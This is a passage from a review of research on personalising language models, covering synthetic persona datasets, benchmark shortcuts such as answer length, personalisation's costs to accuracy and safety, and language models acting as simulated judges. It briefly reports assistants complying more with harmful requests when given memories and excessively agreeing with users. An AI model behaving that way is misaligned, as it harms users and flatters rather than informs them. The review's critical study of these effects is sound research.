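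The construction also suits some methods better than others. The reward model LoRe requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one, as weights drawn from a Dirichlet distribution do. This match gives it an advantage over methods that represent people as ideal points.

### Users defined by who they are

For *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) took attributes such as age and income from published individual records of a US Census Bureau household survey, so that their personas would resemble the US population. They added randomly drawn personality scores, along with quirks and mannerisms from a list. GPT-4 filled in open-ended parts such as lifestyle and rejected about 8.5% of the profiles as inconsistent. The final dataset has 1,586 personas, each described by up to 33 attributes.

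One sample persona is a 73-year-old woman born in the Philippines, a retired manager and Democrat with an income of $178,900. She is extremely outgoing and not very agreeable, likes gardening, and often gestures with her hands when she speaks. Another is a ten-year-old who hums while concentrating and whose profile lists her as too young to have political views.

The prompts are 3,868 questions from PRISM that GPT-4 classified as controversial. Each of the 1,586 personas has preferences on 200 of them, which gives 317,200 preference pairs. For each pair, GPT-4 first answers the question without seeing a profile. It then reads the persona, criticises the answer from that person's point of view and rewrites it. The dataset records the rewritten answer as the preferred one.

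For most purposes, the labels simply assume that the persona would prefer the rewritten answer. Castricato and colleagues checked this by having GPT-4 play the persona and choose between the two answers, and it picked the rewrite 96% of the time. But GPT-4 had also written both answers, so the check mainly shows that it can recognise its own attempt to please a given persona.

Castricato and colleagues assign questions to personas at random. This removes one of PRISM's main problems, that a model can guess who is asking from the topic. But each rewritten answer is made for one persona, so no two personas judge the same pair of answers, and the dataset contains no direct disagreements between them. In every pair, the rewrite is preferred to the original.

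A pooled model could therefore do well just by recognising rewrites, and the instructions to GPT-4 may have made rewrites easy to recognise. They describe the persona as preferring short answers and require the new version to be shorter than the old one. If GPT-4 followed these instructions, a rule that always picks the shorter answer would score close to 100% without any information about the user. Castricato and colleagues don't test such a rule, and until someone does, high accuracy on these pairs is weak evidence of personalisation.

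The researchers did check the role-playing against people. They recruited 80 participants through Prolific and assigned four to each of 20 personas. For each of ten questions, participants had to choose the answer their persona would prefer, ignoring their own tastes, and explain their choice. The researchers then compared the majority answer from three of the four participants with the choices of language models playing the same persona.

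They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4 mostly scored between 0.6 and 0.8. If both options are equally common, this means GPT-4 and the participants agreed on 80% to 90% of the questions. Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large agreed with people even more closely.

This is good evidence that language models and people draw similar conclusions from a profile, but not that the conclusions are right. A participant who imagines what a retired Filipino-American gardener would like may rely on the same stereotypes as GPT-4, and none of the participants was such a woman. Comparing simulated users with the people they represent is a harder test.

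Much of the profile may also be unnecessary. Castricato and colleagues added single attributes to small personas and found that no single attribute had a dominant effect on the choices. In another experiment, models writing answers for a given persona did best when they first summarised the parts of the profile relevant to the question. The summaries most often left out details such as age and lifestyle.

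### When "PRISM" means GPT-4o

A dataset can also combine real people's profiles with invented preferences. PReF learns its basic rewards by comparing how different users judge the same pair of answers. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so their ratings can't be used for this. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore kept the 1,500 participants' profiles but replaced their ratings with invented ones.

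They selected 2,262 controversial prompts from PRISM and took an existing answer to each. A small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, then rewrote each answer to suit a randomly chosen participant, using a version of the PERSONA instructions without the requirement to be brief. For each pair of original and rewritten answers, GPT-4o used the profiles of 50 participants to predict which answer each would prefer. This produced about 110,000 predicted preferences.

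One of the profiles records the real background and views of a woman aged 18 to 24 who was born in Hong Kong and lives in Canada. She wants a chatbot to act like a loyal Canadian friend who gives honest, concise feedback, and she rates the importance of personalisation at 100 out of 100. But GPT-4o chose the answers that the dataset records her as preferring, and it may not have seen any of her ratings of answers in PRISM.

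Shenfeld and colleagues report that, on PRISM, PReF's answers beat unpersonalised ones 77% of the time after five choices from a new user and 80% after ten. Answers written with the participants' own instructions to the chatbot won only 62% of the time. However, GPT-4o made the five or ten choices, and a language model also judged the final answers. The paper discloses the relabelling, but the data appear in its charts simply as PRISM. The results therefore show that PReF can learn how a language model interprets a profile, but not whether it would predict the participants' actual ratings.

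The real ratings may well differ from GPT-4o's predictions, because PRISM participants' survey answers were only a weak guide to their reasons for choosing a model. GPT-4o is given the survey answers and little other information, so its simulated participants probably follow their stated preferences more closely than the real participants did.

### People choosing for someone else

In *PersonaFeedback*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also use invented personas, but have people choose between the answers. They expanded 20 real user profiles into 1,700 personas and used the best 200 for the benchmark. Language models wrote some questions to fit a persona's interests, and others came from a collection of Chinese chatbot conversations. For each question, a model wrote one answer using the relevant parts of the profile, one with 80% of the profile hidden, and one without the profile.

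Nine annotators picked the answer that was most helpful and best matched the persona. The researchers then had four models rewrite the answers to make the competing answers closer in quality, and the annotators judged those too. In one pair, the persona asks how to cheer up when feeling down. The preferred answer suggests philosophy books from the old bookshops on Fuzhou Road and a walk in the Guangfulin Ruins Park to watch people. The rejected answer recommends philosophical reading in general.

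The benchmark has 8,298 such pairs at three levels of difficulty. At the easy level, the better answer is paired with one that is generic or doesn't fit the persona. The other two levels depend on how much the annotators agreed, again measured with a kappa statistic. Pairs above 0.6 are medium and those between 0.4 and 0.6 are hard. Tao and colleagues dropped pairs at or below 0.4.

Dropping those pairs makes the labels more reliable, but it also builds in the assumption that preferences follow from the profile, since it keeps only the pairs where they do. If nine people can't agree on what a persona would want, the profile may not determine the answer, as must often be true of real people.

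The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025. The best of them picked the right answer about 80% of the time overall and about 70% at the hard level. Reasoning models did no better than ordinary chat models. Giving a model the profile helped, but giving it retrieved snippets of content that the persona had supposedly liked helped little. This is not very surprising, because the annotators based their choices on the profile.

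Length is a problem here too, in the opposite direction from PERSONA. At the easy level, on questions written for a specific persona, the answer that a general-purpose reward model rated as more verbose was the preferred one in 84% of pairs. Most chat models scored between 87% and 91% on the same pairs. At the hard level, choosing the more verbose answer was right only 61% of the time, so the hard pairs better test whether a model has used the profile.

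### Preferences that no stereotype predicts

When a language model generates a synthetic user's preferences, another language model may predict them from the same stereotypes, without learning anything from the user's behaviour. *APM* (arbitrary preference mapping; Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) removes this shortcut by making the link between users and preferences arbitrary.

In the standard set-up, each user has one of ten traits, such as being enthusiastic, anxious or verbose, or the opposite of one of them. The trait shows only in the user's writing style, which a language model imitates by rewriting ordinary chatbot prompts. The system under test receives two of the rewritten prompts. Answers vary on ten other qualities, such as being persuasive, casual or gentle. A hidden random table links each trait to one quality and sets whether users with that trait like or dislike it. For example,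 enthusiastic users may like persuasive answers in one run and dislike gentle ones in the next.

The system can learn the table only from feedback. During training, it can have 4,000 simulated users score candidate answers. It then has to answer 1,000 new users, given only their two prompts.

The random table also cancels out the judge's biases. A language model scores how strongly an answer y shows each quality j, and the user's reward is

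r = Σ_j p_j · J_j(y), with p = C · a

where a lists the user's traits, C is the hidden table, p holds the resulting preferences and J_j(y) is the judge's score. Suppose the judge gives every answer from some model 8 out of 10 for persuasiveness, deserved or not. In half of all possible tables where persuasiveness matters to the user, the model gains 8 points, and in the other half it loses 8. The average is zero. The same holds for every quality, so a model that ignores the user has an expected reward of zero whatever the judge's faults.

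Spohn and colleagues show why this is useful. They told a model, Qwen-3.5-27B, to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no user information. A judge that also had no profile rated the model's ordinary answers 1.9 out of 10 for personalisation and these answers 8.9. When the judge had a random profile, scores rose only from 4.9 to 5.5. With APM's kind of scoring, the answers stayed close to the neutral midpoint.

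They then compared several ways of personalising two models. Retrieval finds the three training users whose prompts are most similar and gives the model either their preferred and rejected answers or summaries of their tastes. Prompt optimisation turns the user's prompts into a learned vector that goes in front of the question. Routing uses a small classifier to predict which quality the user cares about most, then adds an instruction such as "be persuasive". The oracle is routing with the correct quality supplied.

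The table shows the ratio of users who preferred the personalised answer to those who preferred the ordinary one, and the percentage-point change in accuracy on three other tests. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and the part of BBQ used here tests for age stereotypes.

| Model and method | Wins per loss | MMLU-Pro | TruthfulQA | BBQ |
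| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, retrieved examples | 0.99 | −2.0 | +5.4 | −4.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, retrieved summaries | 0.98 | −1.6 | +0.7 | −2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompt optimisation | 1.00 | −3.3 | +12.7 | −5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, routing | 1.40 | −3.3 | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, oracle | 1.64 | −2.6 | −4.2 | −6.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B, retrieved examples | 1.17 | −0.3 | −4.2 | −4.6 |
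| Qwen-3.5-27B, retrieved summaries | 1.16 | −2.3 | −6.4 | −7.2 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B, routing | 1.79 | −4.5 | −10.5 | −14.1 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B, oracle | 2.88 | −2.5 | −6.2 | −8.2 |

Routing was clearly the best method on both models. On Qwen, it had 1.79 wins per loss, which is a win with 64% of users, excluding ties. It improved with more evidence, from 1.52 wins per loss with one prompt per user to 2.21 with four. Retrieval helped only the larger model. Prompt optimisation, which the researchers tried only on Llama, didn't help.

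Spohn and colleagues call the losses on general ability and fairness generally small, but routing cut Qwen's accuracy on the age-stereotype questions from 93% to 79%. Routing was the most successful method on Qwen, but it also lowered scores the most on all three tests. In their discussion of limitations, Spohn and colleagues also describe TruthfulQA scores as falling for every method, although scores rose for three of the five methods on Llama.

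APM's arbitrary preferences are its main strength, but they also limit what it measures. Real preferences are not arbitrary. People who write tersely may well like terse answers, and a good product should use that knowledge. APM is designed so that such knowledge doesn't help. It therefore measures how well a system learns an unfamiliar pattern from feedback, which is only part of what the system would need to do for real users.

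### Plentiful labels, steady users

The datasets differ in how much they provide and in whether users can be compared on the same answers.

| Dataset | Invented users | Choices per user | Who decides | Users per pair of answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PReF's trait users | 84 | 100 | GPT-4o | 84 |
| PReF's version of PRISM | 1,500 | About 75 | GPT-4o | 50 |
| PERSONA | 1,586 | 200 | The rewrite always wins | 1 |
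| PersonalLLM | Any number | Any number | Weighted reward models | Any number |
| PersonaFeedback | 200 | About 40 | Nine annotators | 1 |
| APM | 5,000 per run | Any number | A hidden table and a judge | Any number |

When researchers assign the users' preferences themselves, they know what a method should recover. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 label the basic rewards that PReF had learned from the trait users, and the labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", were close to the traits they had assigned. APM includes an oracle that is given the correct guess about what the user wants, which separates errors in guessing from other errors. On Qwen, routing falls well short of the oracle, so much of the difficulty lies in working out what the user wants. This comparison is impossible with real people because nobody can supply the correct guess.

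Synthetic persona datasets assume that users are far more consistent than people are. A PersonalLLM user always picks the answer with the higher score, so the maximum possible accuracy is at or near 100%. The designer also decides how much the users disagree. The size of the gain from personalisation is therefore partly a design choice, and in PersonalLLM changing α is enough to make it larger or smaller.

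PERSONA, PersonaFeedback and the relabelled PRISM also assume that preferences follow from a profile. Two people with the same profile would get much the same answers, and anything about a person that the profile leaves out can't affect the result. This assumption favours methods that put a written profile in the prompt over methods that learn from a user's choices.

Zollo and colleagues accept that their simulated users are not realistic, but argue that they don't have to be. They compare PersonalLLM to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that drove much of the progress in computer vision. Telling 120 breeds of dog apart is not a realistic task either, but methods that did better on ImageNet also did better on practical problems. By the same reasoning, researchers can still use an imperfect simulation to find out which personalisation method is better.

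The argument is partly convincing, because a method that can't learn the tastes of perfectly consistent users with plenty of data is unlikely to work on people. Some evidence also suggests that what a method learns from invented users carries over to real ones. In the test where volunteers preferred PReF's answers to GPT-4o's default answers, PReF learned its basic rewards entirely from the 84 trait users and used the volunteers' own choices only to set the weights.

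The analogy with ImageNet is weaker than it looks, because ImageNet used real photographs with usually correct labels, while PersonalLLM's labels are artificial. A method can rise in PersonalLLM's ranking because its mathematics matches the way the users were made, or for reasons unrelated to the user. In one experiment, Zollo and colleagues showed a small chatbot the answers that the user had liked least, falsely marked as favourites. The chatbot still scored higher than it did with no examples, probably because stronger models had written those answers. A convincing test would rank the same methods on invented users and on real ones and check whether the order is the same.

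Readers can judge such risks only if papers explain whom their personas represent, and many don't. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed persona studies from 2023 to 2025, including PERSONA. Of these, 43% targeted an unspecified general population, and only 35% discussed whether their personas were representative. In 60%, the interactions were unlikely to resemble how people really use chatbots. A third reused an existing persona dataset without changes, so any flaw in a popular dataset spreads to other work.

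The review by Batzner and colleagues covers more than personalised alignment, because their search for the word "persona" also brought in studies where the chatbot itself plays a character. Their checklist is still a sensible minimum for what a paper should report. It covers the task, the population, where the personas came from, how closely the set-up resembles real use, whether others can reproduce it, and how far the results should generalise. PERSONA does well on population, since it names the US and compares its personas with census figures. PersonaFeedback gives much less information about its population, because its personas were developed from 20 real profiles and the paper doesn't identify a population they represent.

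## How much can personalisation gain on a dataset, and what can it cost?

Human datasets, like synthetic ones, differ in how much their users disagree, and so in how much a personalised model can gain. Dong and colleagues proposed measuring a dataset's potential for personalisation before comparing methods on it. They then tested eight methods on three datasets to see whether the measurements predicted the gains and whether the models lost other abilities.

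### Disagreement and consistency

Personalisation can't help where all users agree, so Dong and colleagues count the pairs on which at least one user disagrees with the others. As a stricter measure, they count those on which at least 30% of users disagree with the majority. They also consider how consistent each user is, because no model can predict a random choice.

A minority user is someone who agrees with the majority vote on fewer than half of the pairs. For that person, predicting the majority's choice is worse than guessing at random.

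The room for personalisation is the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the ceiling that users' own consistency allows.

| | Personalized Soups | Reddit TL;DR | PersonalLLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Pairs with any disagreement | 100% | 49% | 87% |
| Pairs where at least 30% depart from the majority | 98% | 27% | 16% |
| Users' agreement with the majority vote | 51–59% | 81–87% | 33–93% |
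| Consistency of each user | Perfect | Unknown | Perfect |

On most of the 87% of PersonalLLM pairs with any disagreement, only one or two of the eight users dissent. One user, who agrees with the majority on 33% of pairs, accounts for much of this disagreement. The share of pairs with any disagreement also rises with the number of users, which makes it hard to compare datasets with different numbers of users. If each user independently departs from the majority on 10% of pairs, at least one user dissents on 41% of pairs when there are five users and on 99% when there are fifty.

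Agreement with the majority vote can also mislead, because each user's own vote counts towards the majority. At least half the voters agree with any majority, so average agreement can't fall below 50%, and Personalized Soups is close to that minimum. With three voters the minimum is 67%. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), which tests a method for predicting individual annotators' judgements, reports that the majority label of three people matched a person's own label 80% of the time for harmlessness and 77% for helpfulness, only about 13 and 10 percentage points above the minimum.

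### Three users and ten pairs

Suppose three users judge the same ten pairs of answers. They all agree on six pairs, and on the other four the third user prefers the answer that the other two reject. A pooled model that always picks the majority's choice is right 100% of the time for the first two users and 60% for the third, so its mean accuracy is 86.7%. A perfect personalised model would score 100%, so personalisation can gain at most 13.3 percentage points.

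Now suppose that people sometimes click on the wrong answer or change their minds, so that each recorded label matches the user's stable preference only 90% of the time. A perfect personalised model then scores 90% for every user, and the pooled model scores 90% for the first two. For the third user, the pooled model matches the label on 90% of the six shared pairs and 10% of the four contested ones, or 58% of all ten.

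| | Users 1 and 2 | User 3 | Mean | Room |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled model, perfect labels | 100% | 60% | 86.7% | 13.3 points |
| Pooled model, 90% reliable labels | 90% | 58% | 79.3% | 10.7 points |

If the labels have reliability q, the personalised model is right on a contested pair with probability q and the pooled model with probability 1 − q. The difference is 2q − 1, so unreliable labels reduce the possible gain from personalisation to that fraction of its full value. The fraction is 0.8 at 90% reliability and 0.4 at 70%, and the lower reliability would leave a possible gain of only 5.3 points.

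The 10.7-point mean also hides how uneven the loss is: the third user loses 32 points and the other two lose nothing. Yet the third user agrees with the majority on 60% of pairs, so doesn't count as a minority user under the 50% rule. No one in Personalized Soups counts as one either, although a pooled model is nearly useless to everybody there. The rule identifies people who systematically oppose the majority, but it misses many others whom a pooled model serves badly.

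Researchers can estimate the reliability of labels by asking people the same question twice. The share of choices people repeat can be lower than the highest accuracy a model could reach, because both answers may contain errors. If every label is 90% reliable, two labels from the same person agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants use what they remember about people, ten participants repeated 68% of their choices after three days. A perfect model could reach 80% accuracy if all their labels were equally noisy, but only 68% if they were certain about some pairs and undecided about the rest.

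Dong and colleagues had no repeated choices, so they used an analogy with Cronbach's alpha, a measure of questionnaire reliability, to suggest that human consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9. Alpha depends on how strongly a questionnaire's items correlate, so it doesn't translate directly into a ceiling on accuracy, and the ceiling for the Reddit summaries remains unknown.

Disagreement also affects whether a method can learn people's tastes. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) proves that models built on shared basic rewards, such as PReF and LoRe, can be learned efficiently only if users' weights on those rewards together cover every direction of taste that could change which answer is best. A simple learner that always acts on its current estimate then has a limited total loss, however long it runs. Without that coverage, the total loss grows at least logarithmically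 with the number of choices. High disagreement doesn't guarantee coverage. For example, two camps with exactly opposite weights disagree on every pair, but their choices reveal only one direction of taste.

### Gains on the three datasets

Dong and colleagues used Llama-2-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023. Two of the eight methods, a ready-made reward model and a pooled model trained on the dataset, ignore the user. Most of the others appeared earlier, including Li and colleagues' learned user embeddings. A simpler variant puts the user's ID in front of the prompt. The table gives mean accuracy with the most training data.

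| Method | Personalized Soups | Reddit TL;DR | PersonalLLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ready-made reward model | 51% | 65% | 62% |
| Pooled model | 49% | 64% | 74% |
| User ID in the prompt | 50% | 61% | 72% |
| Retrieved past choices | 48% | 49% | 51% |
| Variational preference learning | 62% | 64% | 74% |
| Group preference optimisation | 51% | 59% | 81% |
| Separate model for each user | 80% | 62% | 86% |
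| Learned user embeddings | 86% | 68% | 88% |

Learned embeddings performed best on every dataset, beating the pooled model by 37 points on Personalized Soups, 14 on PersonalLLM and 4 on the Reddit summaries. The disagreement figures would suggest this order, though three datasets are a weak test. The two larger gains also come from synthetic users who never contradict themselves, while the Reddit data comes from real people.

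The Reddit result shows that the definition of room includes errors a better pooled model could fix without knowing anything about the user. The pooled model was 64% accurate, which leaves up to 36 points of room, while the majority vote matched each annotator's choices at least 81% of the time. At least 17 of those 36 points therefore reflect the pooled model's failure to predict the majority. Comparing personalised models with the majority vote, as well as with a trained pooled model, would separate this error from the error that comes from users disagreeing with the majority.

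The ranking of methods depends on the amount of training data. With 1,000 training samples from Personalized Soups, separate models reached 74% and learned embeddings 55%. With 10,000 samples, learned embeddings reached 83% and separate models 79%. Sharing a model among people with opposite tastes seems to help only once there is enough data to tell them apart.

Putting a user's retrieved past choices in the prompt did no better than guessing on any dataset. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the limited ability of a 7-billion-parameter model to infer preferences from examples. Current models are far more capable, so this result is weak evidence of how well in-context learning works today.

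### The eighth user

The methods rank differently for the PersonalLLM user who usually disagrees with the majority. This table compares each method's accuracy for that user with its mean accuracy for the other seven.

| Method | Minority user | Mean of the other seven |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled model | 35% | 77% |
| User ID in the prompt | 36% | 79% |
| Separate model for each user | 71% | 82% |
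| Learned user embeddings | 57% | 88% |
| Group preference optimisation | 81% | 71% |

Learned embeddings were the best method on average, but they gave the minority user less than half the gain that group preference optimisation did. Group preference optimisation worked best for the minority user, but its accuracy fell below 50% for two other users. Separate models were the safest choice, because although they did slightly worse than the pooled model for two users, their accuracy was at least 71% for every user.

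Variational preference learning matched the pooled model's accuracy to two decimal places for each of the eight users. Unless this is a copying error, its predictions after training did not depend on its description of the user.

More recent work also finds that a model can do well on average but serve some groups of users much worse than others. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Apple group users into clusters with similar tastes. During reinforcement learning, they compare each answer's reward with the usual reward for that user's cluster, so that the model still learns from users who are hard to please. Tested on records of real people's film choices, the model picked the right film 75.7% of the time with either ten or twenty clusters. But the gap between the best-served and worst-served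 clusters was 11.3 points with ten clusters and 6.9 with twenty. It widened to 26.9 points with fifty, probably because some clusters had too little data.

### From 30 choices to 300

Products also have to serve people who were not in the training data. Dong and colleagues tested this on PersonalLLM, giving each method 30, 100 or 300 preference pairs from each new user. For an upper limit, they trained separate models on the new users' full data, and these models reached 85%.

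| Method | 30 pairs | 100 pairs | 300 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled model, unchanged | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Reward model of the most similar known user | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Pooled model, trained further on the new user | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| Group preference optimisation | 83% | 85% | 85% |

Group preference optimisation nearly reached the limit with 30 pairs, while further training on a few hundred pairs made the pooled model slightly worse. This is strong evidence for methods trained to learn from small samples, at least when the users are invented and consistent. But the new users may have been easier to predict, since the same method had scored only 81% on known users with far more data. Thirty pairs is also more than the median PRISM user has left after Ryan and colleagues' filtering.

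### What the training damaged

Personalisation might also make a model worse at things that everyone wants from it, a loss that Dong and colleagues call the personalisation tax. To measure it, they took the ready-made reward model, which its developers had already trained for safety and reasoning, and trained it further on the three datasets. They then used RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is clearly better, to check whether the model still scored that answer higher.

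| Further training | Safety | Reasoning | Chat | Difficult chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92% | 84% | 96% | 60% |
| Personalized Soups, pooled | 70% | 58% | 65% | 49% |
| Personalized Soups, separate models | 82% | 77% | 76% | 58% |
| Reddit TL;DR, pooled | 87% | 83% | 95% | 58% |
| Reddit TL;DR, separate models | 93% | 84% | 97% | 62% |
| PersonalLLM, pooled | 83% | 75% | 91% | 47% |
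| PersonalLLM, separate models | 88% | 83% | 94% | 55% |

Dong and colleagues report in their abstract that personalisation can cause up to 20% "safety misalignment", but their detailed scores don't support blaming personalisation for a loss of that size. Separate models lost at most 10 points on safety and 7 on reasoning, and their 20-point loss was in ordinary chat. The pooled model lost 22 points on safety and 26 on reasoning, and scored lower than the separate models in all twelve comparisons in the table.

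So the damage came from further training on these preferences, and giving each user a separate model reduced it. Contradictory labels are a likely cause, since the losses were largest on Personalized Soups, where the users disagree about everything. Personalisation shows a loss only when compared with no further training. For a developer choosing between a pooled and a personalised model, these results favour personalisation on safety as well as accuracy.

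The scores also measure reward models. A reward model that ranks an unsafe answer too highly may lead to an unsafe chatbot, but Dong and colleagues didn't train a chatbot to test this.

Wang, Peters and colleagues did train language models, and found almost no loss of general knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, Qwen3-8B stayed within 0.06 points of its original 71.29% after personalised training. The smaller Gemma-2B lost at most 0.6 points from 57.27%. However, MMLU doesn't test safety, and the training tasks were narrow, such as choosing films and writing reviews. The larger losses from routing in Spohn and colleagues' APM experiments show that newer models can still lose performance.

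### Losing correct answers

Many current assistants personalise without training, by putting a profile or remembered facts into the prompt. This leaves the model unchanged but can still change its answers to factual questions. In *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025) added a relevant preference, such as a wish for concise answers, to multiple-choice questions from three existing tests. They calculated the breakage rate, the share of previously correct answers that became wrong.

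The breakage rate was about 5% for GPT-4.1 and Llama-3-70B, 11.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 26% for Mistral-7B. One cause was that a request for brevity could cut short the reasoning a model needed. Breakage doesn't measure the net change in accuracy, because it ignores wrong answers that become right. It also includes some ordinary variation, since a model that answers the same question twice may be right only once.

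Okite and colleagues reduced the problem by having a model answer without the preference and then adapt that answer to the user. For Llama-3-70B, the share of cases in which the model either got the facts wrong or ignored the preference fell from 9% to 6.5%.

Other papers report similar harms. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) describes how a user's history can bias factual answers towards whatever fits that user. In *PrefDisco* (2025), where models had to ask questions to discover people's preferences, 29% of attempts to personalise fitted those preferences less well than a generic answer did, and every model got worse at mathematical reasoning. According to *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026), even harmless memories made assistants more likely to comply with harmful requests in most categories, and the size of the increase depended on the design of the memory system.

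### Too much personalisation

A correct and safe answer can still mention the user's divorce in reply to a question about tax. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) calls this over-personalisation and distinguishes three types: irrelevant personal references, repetition of the same details across different questions, and excessive agreement with the user. Across six models and four memory systems, scores were 26% to 61% lower than for the same model without memory. The more elaborate systems tended to do worse than simple retrieval. One reason for the lower scores is that memory systems returned something even when nothing stored was relevant, and the models then gave the memories more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length.

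A model without memories is bound to do well on a test of over-personalisation, because it has almost nothing to over-personalise with. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a control set of questions for which the memories are useful. Across the 18 models tested, irrelevant memories affected the median model's answers in 53% of the test cases. This figure does not show how often such failures happen in everyday use, because the researchers used a search algorithm to find combinations of memories and questions that provoke failures, and they counted a case as failed if any one of three answers was bad.

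GPT-4o failed on only 13% of the irrelevant-memory cases, but it failed to make full use of helpful memories in 53% of the control cases. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 18% and 2%, so a model can be fairly good at both ignoring irrelevant memories and using helpful ones. Crude filtering didn't achieve this. When Pulipaka and colleagues let models see only memories whose measured similarity to the question was at least 60%, use of irrelevant memories fell from 50% to zero, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%.

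Personalisation can also make a model leave out options the user would have found useful. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models open-ended questions that called for advice. For each question, they pooled the options the models suggested and identified those that would be useful to a given user. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87% of the useful options without a user profile and 34% with one. Some omissions varied with the user's gender or age. Any short list scores low on this measure, even a well-chosen one, so part of the drop may come from narrowing that a user would want in a personal recommendation.

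They also told the models to consider first whether the personal information was necessary. For Claude Haiku 4.5, this raised the score for avoiding irrelevant references from 16 to 91 out of 100, but the share of useful options rose only from 31% to 39%. Models seem to be able to stop mentioning the profile easily, while it still influences what they suggest.

None of these tests involves asking the people concerned whether they mind. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on their real memories.

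| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | No preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use memories only if they clearly help | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories wherever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The first two differences are small enough to be due to chance, but pushing personalisation as far as possible probably made answers worse. The researchers had selected questions on which memory changed the answer substantially, so the effect over all questions would be smaller. Results under the middle instruction also varied by model. Participants preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memory by 48% to 37%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without it by 60% to 31%.

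## Can a language model stand in for the user?

Asking people which answers they prefer is slow and expensive, so many studies of personalisation use a language model to play the user. A simulated user can judge finished answers as a given person would, or also hold the whole conversation in that person's place. Judging is easier because conversing also requires coming up with the person's questions and reactions. Researchers have tested both roles against the choices of the people being simulated.

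### Judging from a profile

In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) ran an early test of simulated judges. They gave language models a real person's demographic profile and two options, and asked which option was that person's.

| Dataset | What the model had to identify | GPT-4's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal Reddit | The answer the person probably wrote | 94.6% |
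| PRISM | The chatbot answer the person rated higher | 72.8% |
| OpinionQA | The person's reply to an opinion-survey question | 63.5% |
| Empathic Conversations | The person's written response to a news article | 59.1% |

The Reddit task has little to do with preferences, because only one of the two answers openly reflects the profile. On the other three tasks, agreement with the real person was lower than the 80% or more that earlier work had found for language models judging general quality.

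Even the PRISM figure owes little to the profile. The paper gives an accuracy of 68.5% when the judge knew nothing about the user, so the profile added about four points. (The paper says that this comparison used Cohere's Command R+, but the figures with a profile are GPT-4's. Command R+ scored 72.0% with a profile, which would make the gain 3.5 points.)

The profiles seem to be the main limit. For 300 of the survey questions, three strangers read the same profile as GPT-4 and predicted the person's reply. Their majority answer was right 63.3% of the time and GPT-4 was right 62.3%, so neither did well. GPT-4 and volunteers mostly agreed in the human check on PERSONA, but they were judging what an invented person would like, so there was no real reply to check their answers against.

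A newer judge and richer profiles help a little. *P-GenRM* reports a test in which OpenAI's o3 predicted choices in a sample of PRISM. It scored 62.4% with no information about the user and 63.3% with demographics. It did best, at 66.2%, when it had the participant's own instructions to a chatbot and a list of the qualities they cared about, and wrote a persona before judging. These figures are lower than GPT-4's, probably because Dong, Hu and Collier left out refusals and pairs with nearly equal ratings.

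Language models do much better when they only have to apply a preference that someone has written down. *PREF* (Fu, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) tested a judging method on questions with four possible answers, only one of which suited the user. For instance, a user who dislikes fish might ask for a Japanese dish. Four models, including small ones, scored between 92% and 98%. But a model can judge very well whether an answer follows a stated preference and still judge poorly what a person would like, so results on the first task are no evidence about the second.

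### Keeping only the confident cases

Dong, Hu and Collier proposed that the judge also rate its certainty from 1 to 100, and that researchers keep only judgements rated above 80. GPT-4's accuracy on these judgements rose to 90% on PRISM and 80% on the opinion survey.

The filter removes most of the data, because GPT-4 was confident about only 120 of 991 PRISM pairs and 480 of 3,015 survey replies. The margin of error for a win rate is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 comparisons and about 9 with 120.

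A bigger problem is that the remaining cases may not test whether the model uses the profile. When the researchers cut the PRISM profile from nine items to the person's religion alone, GPT-4 was still confident about 92 pairs and got 81 of them (88%) right. By the paper's counts, its accuracy over all pairs was 72.7% with either profile. Dong, Hu and Collier explain that one answer in a PRISM pair is often so much better that the user's identity hardly matters.

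On PRISM, the judge is confident mostly in cases where personal taste matters little. Suppose a personalised model beats a pooled one only on questions where tastes differ. If the judge is unsure about those questions and researchers discard them, the two models will appear tied.

The survey results are more encouraging. The two replies to an opinion question are equally well written, so only the profile can give a judge reason to be confident. When the profile was reduced to religion alone, the number of confident judgements fell from 480 to 10, so GPT-4's stated certainty depended on how much information the profile contained. But the filter probably favours people whose opinions are typical of their demographic group, and personalisation matters most for people whose opinions are not.

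Accuracy above the threshold also varies between judges. Llama 3 70B was confident about 758 of 998 PRISM pairs and right on only 75% of those. GPT-3.5 was no more accurate on the survey when it was confident than when it wasn't. Anyone who filters by certainty should therefore report how many cases remain and how well the same judge does on them without a profile.
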